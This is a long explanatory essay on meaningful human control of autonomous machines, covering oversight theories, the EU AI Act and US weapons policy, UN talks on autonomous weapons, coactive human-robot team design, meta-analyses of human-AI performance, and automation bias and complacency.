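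The manager has to keep the fence in good repair, because the shuttle's software can't make up for a hole in it. Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, was more cautious about driverless vehicles in general. He thought full automation could in principle remain under meaningful human control, but that the technology and law of the time made this difficult. He preferred systems with a human driver or a supervisor, possibly a remote one.

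### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask a narrower question. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what an overseer needs in order to do that. They list four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the machine does or the effects it has.
- Access to knowledge: she can find out the relevant facts about the machine and the situation.
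- Self-control: she can make a decision and act on it, which exhaustion or panic might prevent.
- Fitting intentions: she actually means to do what the role requires.

On one view, an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. The driver in the example had causal power, self-control and good intentions but lacked knowledge.

Each account catches some failures that the other can miss.

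| Case | Tracking and tracing | Conditions for effective oversight |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS reverses the pilot's correction after five seconds | Fails tracking | Pilot lacks lasting causal power |
| Image software looks for snow instead of wolves | Fails tracking | Caught only if the overseer can discover the fault |
| Engineers know a weapon's limits but its users do not | Fails tracing if the engineers leave responsibility to the users | Users lack knowledge |
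| An overseer approves everything so that she can go home early | Can pass if the machine works well and another person meets the tracing condition | Overseer lacks fitting intentions |
| A commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack | Passes, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails if her role includes preventing unlawful harm |
| A shuttle runs in a fenced lane with no overseer | Can pass | There is no overseer to assess |

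The conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues concern the person overseeing the machine, so they are more useful to an employer who is hiring or training one. Tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement, including design decisions made years earlier, so they are better for identifying a company that has put a capable person in charge of a badly designed machine.

The row on the unlawful attack is the most surprising. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a machine to be morally acceptable. That is reasonable, since a murderer also controls his knife. But it means that people who want meaningful human control in order to protect civilians also need a way to ensure that the controller's intentions are good.

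### Whose reasons the machine should track

As a robotaxi approaches a crossing, its passenger wants to catch a train, a pedestrian wants to cross, and the city wants traffic to keep moving. The car can't act on all of their reasons, so somebody has to decide which ones it should act on.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that which reasons a machine should respond to depends on the setting. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, along with some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's personal interpretation of them. They admit that people who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant.

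This answer works fairly well for traffic, where legislators have already settled most of the conflicts, but less well for the delivery robot that has to choose between bringing a painkiller on time and keeping the ward quiet. Until somebody ranks those two reasons, engineers have no standard to test the robot against. The tracking condition at least makes the missing ranking obvious, and the argument from legitimacy gives the patients a claim to help decide it.

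The account is also inconsistent. A car passes its test by following the law instead of the driver, but the commander's weapon passes when it follows her instead of the law. If her reasons are enough for the weapon, a speeding driver's reasons should be enough for the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could avoid this inconsistency by separating the question of whether any human controls the machine from the question of whether the right human does. The commander's weapon would then be under human control, but not the right human's. Most of the public debate is about whether the right human is in control.

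### Machines that nobody can reach

In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues doubt that meaningful human control can work everywhere. Water absorbs radio waves, cables limit a vehicle's range, and acoustic signals arrive after a long delay. The operator of a long-range underwater vehicle therefore can't supervise each of its decisions.

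Albrecht and colleagues conclude that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy, even where communication is good. People automate a task to make it faster or to keep humans out of danger, and much of that benefit disappears if a person has to assess every important decision. If a company keeps the speed anyway, the person ends up approving decisions without the time or expertise to judge them. Even an expert with enough time may show automation bias, which means giving the machine's answer too much weight.

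Their conclusion depends on their definition, which requires a human to take part in the machine's individual decisions, or at least to monitor them where less is at stake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, hold that a person can control a machine from far away and long in advance. Suppose engineers send an underwater vehicle to map the seabed. They keep it out of areas with divers and program it to surface whenever it is unsure of its position. Nobody can contact it for six hours, but it can still meet the tracking and tracing conditions. It would be much harder to prepare an armed vehicle in this way if it had to tell a warship from a ferry.

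In practice the two positions are fairly close. Albrecht and colleagues would give up full autonomy where responsibility is essential, as with weapons, and instead use machines that advise or assist people. Where the risk is demonstrably low and there are no special ethical concerns, they think other safeguards can replace meaningful human control. They cite European guidelines that call for more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight. They also call meaningful human control the only answer so far to responsibility gaps, which overlooks proposals such as Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check".

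### Certifying the machine beforehand

On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One investigation found 130 human errors that helped cause the accident.

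Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, discusses this case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The F-15 pilots made the final decision themselves, but under time pressure and with bad information. Cummings argues that such control is hard to call meaningful. She would instead require "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. A senior official certifies that a target is legitimate and states under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces must also prove that the weapon identifies targets and responds to changing events better than people would in similar circumstances.

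According to Cummings, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for stationary, well-mapped targets, which it can hit from more than 1,000 miles away more accurately than a pilot can. In 2019 she thought weapons relying on machine learning were far from meeting it for moving targets. Image software failed on vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side, which are common on battlefields. If a weapon ever proved better than people, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. She would also abolish American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

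Cummings's other main example shows a weakness in her proposal. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had provided the wrong coordinates and the reviewers missed the mistake. The satellite-guided bomb hit the coordinates it was given, so testing it more thoroughly would not have prevented the error. Cummings replies that officials can make mistakes in choosing targets but that it is clear who is accountable for them, which may help the victims' families but would not have saved the journalists.

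A certificate can also go out of date, for example if families take shelter in a warehouse the night after an official approves it as a target. Certification therefore needs conditions under which it lapses, and preferably somebody who can call off the attack. It also needs reliable tests, but Cummings admits that engineers don't know how to predict when image software will misidentify something. She concludes that people should keep identifying moving targets for now.

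Certification and meaningful human control overlap more than her title suggests. An official who understands a weapon, sets limits on it and accepts responsibility for its effects would meet the tracing condition. Testing the weapon in varied circumstances is also the obvious way to check whether it meets the tracking condition.

The main dispute is whether a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that one must. Roorda argues that commanders can keep control by following NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but they doubt that procedures are enough. A general can sign the form for using an autonomous drone without knowing what she needs to know about it. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what she would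 have to consider, including whether the drone can comply with the law in that place, how likely the enemy is to hack it and whether her staff could switch it off immediately.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency patients, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias and stop the system in a safe state. When software identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border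 authorities.

These requirements come close to two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, causal power and access to knowledge. Article 14 does less for self-control, because telling an overseer about automation bias may make her more careful but won't give her more time for each case. Article 14 does not cover fitting intentions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a hospital could meet that requirement and still pay its overseers by the number of cases they approve.

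Article 14 covers only half of the tracing condition, because it concerns whether the overseer understands the system, not whether she understands her moral responsibility for what it does. It also doesn't directly require tracking, though the Act's separate rules on accuracy and risk management might catch software that looks for snow.

Most of the high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes.

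### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. Human judgment covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control.

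The directive is therefore closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven than to people who want a human decision before every attack. It contains a version of the tracking condition, because tests must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. At least on paper, the reasons that count are those of the commander and operator, and civilians' interests are considered through the law of war.

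The directive also covers much of the tracing condition. Training must teach commanders and operators what the weapon can and cannot do, and people must determine that its use will be careful and lawful. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

The directive's main omission is that it does not require a human to have causal power at the moment of attack. The armed forces must be able to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways, but nobody has to approve or watch each attack. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" chosen by an operator. If an operator can choose a group just by describing it, the weapon may still determine who fits the description.

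### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the expert group asked whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. Asaro and Roorda disagree on this same question.

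The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the wording did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the rest. The final version leaves out references to predictability and reliability, which matter for tracking, and to explainability and traceability, which matter for tracing. It also leaves out design and development, the stage at which both Cummings and the Delft philosophers want people to exercise much of their control.

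Delegates even argued about word order. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean participant's account, describes how "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The United States wanted the new order, and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported it. Egypt objected that control means little without judgment, and that a state might now claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such a state would provide causal power without knowledge. A United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the old order but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

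After days of pressure, Ireland and Norway got a new sentence added, which says that however people exercise control, they must judge which measures the law of war requires and carry them out. For example, a commander might limit where and for how long a drone can operate, or make sure she can stop it if civilians appear.

Another dispute concerned the definition of the weapons. The Red Cross, Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted it to refer to a "group of specific targets", but the final text has "the specific group of targets". According to OhmyNews, Pakistan objected that a profile, such as people who wear uniforms or carry weapons, might count as a specific group. A machine that picked out individuals who fitted it would then fall outside the definition. Directive 3000.09 has the same ambiguity.

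The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the agreement includes no commitment to binding rules, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had called for negotiations at a General Assembly committee.

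The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and its working paper (ICRC, 2026) also proposes restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. These limits would remove many of the cases that the software can't handle, roughly as the fence does for the shuttle. A weapon that could attack only radar stations wouldn't have to tell a soldier from a farmer carrying a spade, although somebody would still have to check for a farmhouse next to the radar.

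## How human-machine teams are designed

A fence and a speed cap can keep a driverless shuttle under control because few unexpected things enter its lane, but a fence can't remove the unexpected from a collapsed building. A robot searching one for survivors will meet gaps, tilted slabs and hanging cables that its designers never saw, and the operator outside sees them only through its cameras. Engineers often describe the two as a team because the operator can't go in and the robot can't judge everything it finds.

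### What makes a team

In a human-machine team, the human and the machine do interdependent parts of one task and adjust to each other. They also need a shared account of the goal so that their adjustments serve the same result. A carpenter and a saw are not a team, because the carpenter does all the adjusting. A technician supervising thirty delivery robots comes closer, because he can correct any of them, but the robots don't adjust to whether he is alert, busy or asleep.

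Suppose the nurse is late to collect a delivery because a patient has fallen. A robot under ordinary supervision waits at the ward door until she comes. In a team, the software would detect that she hadn't answered, send the robot to the next ward and message her that it would be back in ten minutes. Meanwhile, she would see patients who don't need the medicine. Each changes plans because of the other, and both still work toward getting every dose to a patient by eight o'clock. Only the nurse understands why the deadline matters, but having it in the robot's software is enough to coordinate their work.

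Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, compare teamwork to playing a duet. The notes may be the same as in a solo, but the players also have to keep time with each other, which takes skills a soloist doesn't need. Johnson and Vera call the equivalent skills "teaming intelligence" and argue that machines need more of it as they become more capable. One of their examples is the US Department of Defense, whose investments in autonomy raised its operating costs instead of lowering them.

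### Whether a machine can be a teammate

The researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass wrote that "robots fail as teammates", in a passage quoted with approval by *Hitting the Books*, a book extract that argues against humanlike robots. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Calling a robot a teammate implies that it can fill a human role.
2. People who believe this will treat the robot like a human teammate.
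3. The robot cannot do what people expect of a human teammate.
4. So people will react badly when it lets them down.

The third premise is somewhat persuasive. A rescue worker expects her partner to notice that she is exhausted, to guess what she is about to do, and to care whether she gets out. A robot has no sense of self and no humanlike picture of what she is thinking. The same extract cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that people may become attached to humanlike robots and misuse them, misunderstand what they are for, or expect them to take responsibility. The last risk is the most serious. A robot can't share the blame for a failure as a human teammate can, so its share may fall on the operator, making him a moral crumple zone.

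Route Fifty's *5 ways to help robots work together with people* (2018) argues that people should not try to replicate themselves in machines, because a robot that mimics human social behaviour may give its teammates unrealistic expectations. It recommends that people and robots have distinct roles but know each other's jobs and help when necessary. It attributes the disastrous response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 partly to a lack of this kind of coordination between agencies.

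Some engineers also dispute the third premise. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues describe software that gives robots shared mental models of the task and the team. *The Case for Teamwork* (2019), a letter replying to Johnson and Vera, points out that researchers have been developing theories and computational models of machine teamwork for three decades. Such software could help a robot predict what the rescue worker will do next, but it wouldn't make the robot care about her or be answerable for leaving her behind.

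"Teammate" therefore fairly describes how some machines work, but it can mislead people about what to expect from them. A hospital could have its robots and nurses adjust to each other without telling the nurses that the robots are colleagues. Teammates also don't need equal authority. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for making machines better team players, including that machines should defer to people.

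### Who has control at each moment

With a fixed division of tasks, each party has authority over its own part throughout the job. The operator might choose which rooms to search while the robot's software chooses the route to each room. This makes it clear who decides what, but the party better suited to a task may change during the job. The software may be good at finding a route across a flat floor but poor at finding one over a heap of bricks, where the operator could help if the design allowed it.

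*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that dividing up tasks is not enough for close collaboration. It quotes an observation from organisation theory that assigning tasks seems to eliminate coordination problems if people take the assignment literally. But in practice, what one party should do next often depends on how the other's part has gone.

In traded control, one party at a time controls the whole activity. The delivery robot's software drives until the technician takes the joystick, and then he drives until he gives control back. The technician usually keeps the right to take over. According to The Robot Report, the second-place team in the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for disaster robots, let its operator take control when the robot seemed unable to work out what to do. Traded control works best when the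 person has time to understand the situation before taking over, which an emergency may not allow.

Under shared control, the human and the machine act on the same thing at once. For example, a car's lane-keeping system can turn the steering wheel with a motor while the driver's hands are on it, and the two turning forces add together. Suppose the motor can apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque and the driver can easily apply 10. If she steers around a cyclist and the motor pushes back toward the centre of the lane, she feels the resistance but still gets around him. She has the final say because the engineers limited the motor's torque. A 20 newton-metre motor could overpower her even with her hands on the wheel. Similarly, the Boeing 777's control wheel pushes back when a pilot banks too steeply, but the pilot can overpower it.

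Adaptive automation changes the division of work during the task, often in response to the person's workload. The hospital might set its robots to wait for the technician's approval before any detour, unless he already has five unanswered requests, in which case they would take the detour without him. Whoever chose that limit has decided when the technician loses authority over detours. He would lose it when the hospital is busy, which may be during a fire, when he most wants it.

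The technician could instead choose the setting himself, but this gives him another decision to make when he is busiest. Johnson and colleagues, who have built such systems, report that the main difficulty is deciding what to change and when, because the effects of a change on everything else are hard to predict. If the technician doesn't notice a change, he may also be confused about whether he or the machine is deciding.

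Collaborative control lets the robot ask the person questions. In the roboticist Fong's 2001 thesis, a robot that was unsure about something in its path sent a picture to a handheld computer. It could ask the person to identify what it had detected ("Are these rocks?") or to make a decision ("Can I drive through?"). If the person didn't answer in time, authority passed to the robot, which decided for itself.

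The deadline makes this arrangement fragile when one person helps many robots. Suppose each robot asks one question a minute and waits twenty seconds for an answer, and the operator takes ten seconds to answer each question. He can answer six questions a minute, so with thirty robots the software will make at least four-fifths of the decisions, even though the rule is still that his answer prevails. A safer design would make a robot stop when it gets no answer, but then most of the thirty would be standing still.

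### Observing, predicting and directing each other

Johnson and colleagues propose starting a team's design with how the people and machines need each other, instead of with how much autonomy to give the machine. They define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the job can't go ahead without help, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move something heavier. Others are soft, meaning help is optional but would make the work faster or more reliable. A person manages a soft dependency when she mentions that she is running late or warns a colleague to watch his step.

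Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog to help her find the way then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, when engineers give a robot more autonomy, the operator often needs a new way to find out what the robot is about to do.

Coactive design has three requirements, which apply in both directions:

- Observability: each party can find out the relevant facts about the other's state and about what the other has learned of the task and surroundings.
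- Predictability: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Designers aim to provide enough of each to support the relationships they want. An operator who gets every reading from every joint of a robot may miss the one that shows the robot is about to fall.

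### A search robot crossing rubble

A designer using Johnson and colleagues' method breaks a task into parts, then rates how well one party can do each part and how much the other could help. The task might be getting a two-legged robot across a heap of rubble to a room where someone may be trapped, while its operator works from outside over a radio link with a half-second delay.

| Part of the crossing | Robot alone | Help the operator could give |
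|---|---|---|
| Keep its balance | Reliable | None, because his commands would arrive too late |
| Measure the height of a step | Reliable | Little, because distances are hard to judge on his screen |
| Choose where to put each foot | Usually reliable | Move a planned step away from a loose brick |
| Judge whether a slab will hold | Unreliable | Recognise cracked or unsupported concrete |
| Tell a person from a pile of clothes | Unreliable | Recognise a hand or a face |

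The first row shows that the robot must balance by itself, so the engineers should put a lot of work into its walking software. The fourth row describes a task on which the robot and the operator could cooperate. To help with the slab, the operator must be able to observe it, which requires front and side views and the robot's measurement of its tilt. To predict the robot's movements, he needs to see its planned footsteps on the screen before it takes them. He also needs to know that it will always stop and prompt him when its software rates a surface as uncertain. To direct it, he needs a way to move a footstep or mark the whole slab as off limits.

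If the designers left out predictability, the operator would find out about a bad step only after the robot had taken it, and the half-second delay would make any correction later still. If they left out directability, he could see the robot walking onto a slab he knew was cracked but be unable to redirect it.

The robot's software also has to observe, predict and direct the operator. It can observe whether he has this robot's picture open. It can predict from his earlier answers that he will probably take about 15 seconds to reply. At 20 centimetres a second, the robot walks 3 metres in that time, so it should ask about the slab at least 3 metres before reaching it. It can direct him by sounding an alert and highlighting the crack.

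The designers still need a rule for who prevails if the operator marks the slab as safe and the software rates it as unstable. They might let him forbid a crossing immediately but make him look at the tilt measurement before he can order one, because refusing usually causes only a delay, while a fall could destroy the robot or bury the survivor.

### Coactive design in a robot contest

Johnson and colleagues used this method in the first phase of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a simulation contest in 2013. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over mud, hills and debris, drive a car, and connect a hose to a tap. DARPA imposed a delay of at least half a second and limited the data that teams could send, partly to encourage them to make their robots autonomous. Johnson's team, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, accepted a penalty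 for using more data so that its operator could take part. The operator left most of the walking to the robot on flat ground and gradually became more involved on difficult ground, without having to switch modes.

The hose task shows what happened when the team left out each requirement. The engineers first recorded the movements of a successful grasp as a script, which the robot replayed. The robot could not check that it was holding the hose, and the script gave the operator no chance to check, so the attempts often failed. The engineers then made the script run one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance. The operator could now observe and predict what the robot would do, but if something was wrong he could only abort the script and start again. Finally, the engineers let him change, repeat or skip any step.

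In the five hose runs of the contest, the team used 50 scripts, and half needed some intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, but each time the team recovered by trying again or using another method. The operator gave 99 percent of his arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and the rest by controlling individual joints. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of the five runs, though an engineer who looked only at how often operators used it might have removed it.

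IHMC won with 52 of a possible 60 points. The runner-up scored 39, although its robot also fell 12 times, which fits Johnson and colleagues' view that their system did well because it could recover from mistakes. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) report in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the team came first or second in all three phases, including the later ones with real robots.

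This is encouraging but weak evidence for coactive design. The winners evaluated their own method, and the teams also differed in walking software and operator skill. A better test would give the same operators the same robot with and without the ability to observe, predict and direct it.

### Whether teams perform better

Johnson and Vera argue that people and machines could often do better together than either alone. They noted in 2019 that safety drivers at the best self-driving car company prevented a crash about every 50,000 miles, while human drivers had one injury crash about every 1.5 million miles. The comparison makes the cars look worse than they were, because many of the prevented crashes would have injured nobody. It is also out of date, because Waymo's cars have a low crash rate without safety drivers.

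Their evidence from aviation has held up better. They cite a 2013 study in which commercial pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. If even one in ten thousand of those situations would have led to an accident without a pilot, there would be accidents every day without pilots. However, the pilots were reporting their own successes, and nobody knows how many of the situations the automation would have handled.

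A direct test measures the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found 106 experiments of this kind from January 2020 to June 2023, which gave them 370 effect sizes, or standardised comparisons. They used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Leaving out the correction, their two measures are

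$$g_{\text{augmentation}} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{both}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}, \qquad g_{\text{synergy}} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{both}} - \max(\bar{x}_{\text{human}},\, \bar{x}_{\text{AI}})}{s}$$

A human-machine team shows augmentation if the machine helps the person, and synergy only if the team does better than either would alone. On average, the teams showed augmentation but did worse than the better party alone.

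In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a new review limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to find studies and extract the results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. The results were similar to those of the first review.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
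| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with the better party alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 171 |

A manager who compares staff who use AI with staff who don't will probably see an improvement. But this comparison doesn't show whether the AI would have done better alone, and neither do most of the newer studies, because they didn't test the AI without people.

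In the 2024 review, humans and AI working together did better than either alone when the human was stronger (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people made the final decision after seeing an AI's answer. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

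A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently, and that people keep the answer when both are right. The combined score then depends on how often people choose correctly when exactly one of the two is right. On the birds, they did so in about 86 percent of those cases, compared with 61 percent if they had always trusted themselves. On the reviews, they did so in about 60 percent, compared with 69 percent if they had always followed the AI. These figures are approximate because the mistakes may not be independent; a blurred photograph, for example, may fool both.

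People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, so the results bear on human precedence. They support the reliability argument against it, since people who could overrule a better machine made its decisions worse on average. But the machine's advice improved people's decisions on tasks at which they were still better, which is a reason to keep them in charge of those tasks.

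The type of task also mattered in the 2024 analysis. Combinations of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (+0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes this could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommended research on generative AI for creative tasks. The 2026 review covers only generative AI, and its overall average is still negative, so a more capable type of AI hasn't been enough to produce synergy.

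The most useful finding added in 2026 is that combinations did better, by both measures, when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In most of the others, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two decisions, so the person had to recognise the AI's mistakes and avoid making new ones.

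This finding is still tentative. Its *p*-value for synergy is 0.031, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one *p*-value falls below 0.05. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using simpler tasks. The evidence on explanations, which are one form of observability, is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 results, but in the 2026 results people improved more with AI when it explained its answers.

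The automated method could also have introduced errors. A second AI system checked samples of 30 papers and agreed with 90 percent of the decisions made from abstracts and 83 percent of those made from full papers. It found no wrong figures in the extracted results, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different AI systems may make the same mistakes. The loss compared with the better party seems fairly robust, since it remained significant when they excluded unusual experiments, although it shrank to −0.20.

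Neither average applies much to the rubble, because measuring synergy requires a task that the human and the machine can each attempt alone, and the operator can't enter the building. In the DARPA contest, IHMC's robot could not recognise the hose and its operator could not reach it, so either alone would have scored close to zero. The reviews are more relevant to a hospital that has software for reading scans and plans to have a doctor check every result. If the software is already more accurate than the doctor, the hospital should first find out whether her corrections improve the results. It may do better to give her only the scans she reads more accurately than the software.

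## How close human-machine coupling fails

When an autopilot disconnects in cloud, the pilot has to act on whatever she knows at that moment. She and the aircraft are closely coupled, which means that each one's next action depends on the other's, with little time or slack to correct a mistake. A doctor who is unsure about a scan has more time, and can put it aside and look again after lunch.

The idea of "tight coupling" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear plants, chemical works and other dangerous systems. In a tightly coupled system, processes can't wait, steps have to follow a fixed order, and there is little spare time, material or equipment. Perrow was most worried about systems that are also complex, where small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. He argued that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however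 careful people are, which is why he called these accidents normal.

Perrow wrote about whole plants, where the coupling hardly changes from day to day, but the coupling between one person and one machine can change in a second. While the delivery robot waits at a junction, the technician can take as long as he likes. Once it is rolling at 1.5 metres a second toward a patient 3 metres away, he has two seconds. If he needs five seconds to make sense of the picture on his screen, he will be too late to protect the patient, even though he has the right to stop the robot.

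### Lost awareness

People who watch a machine do a task tend to lose track of the task. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next), tested this with Esin Kiris in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They varied how much of the deciding the person did, from all to none, and then made the program fail. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less situation awareness, and people with poorer awareness took longer to decide after the failure.

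Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, rather than boredom. A person choosing a route has to work out what each piece of information means for the choice, but someone watching a program choose can look at the same information without doing so. If this is right, a camera that checks whether an overseer's eyes are on the screen will not detect much of the problem.

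Other people who monitor automation stop checking it, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that this happens when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulator by hand while automation watched the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when it was equally reliable throughout, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the failures.

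"Complacency" is therefore slightly unfair. The participants put their attention where it seemed to do the most good, which is sensible until the automation fails. The driver in the 2016 Tesla crash relied on his car in the same way. Banks, Shaw and Large note in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* that the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, or about 1 percent. Rafaela Vasquez had ridden the same route in Tempe 73 times before her car hit somebody.

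One countermeasure is to leave part of the work to the person. Endsley and David Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), with thirty people doing a simulated control task at various levels of automation. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. The countermeasure therefore helps during rare failures but reduces performance the rest of the time.

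A slide presentation on NASA's website describes the same trade-off. The more a task is automated, the more people gain when the automation works and the more they lose when it fails. The presentation proposes avoiding this trade-off through transparency, meaning displays that keep people aware of what the automation is doing, and raises the possibility that this is "a free lunch". That might be true for some tasks, but a display helps only people who look at it, and the participants who had other tasks were not looking.

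Carmakers have mostly tried to keep drivers attentive with alerts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University report, describes Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023. A software update made the alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored their responsibilities. Four months later, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into the updated feature. Kahn and colleagues say it isn't clear how well the changes work. Even a perfect alert can only get a driver's hands back on the wheel and her eyes back on the road, and she then has to work out what is happening.

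### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms, which Kahn and colleagues call errors of commission, where people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss what it fails to flag. A nurse makes an error of commission if she gives the dose on the robot's label although the chart says otherwise, and an error of omission if she misses an allergy because the software didn't flag it. The two errors can have different causes. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates wrong advice, which triggers the bias, from missing advice, which exposes complacency.

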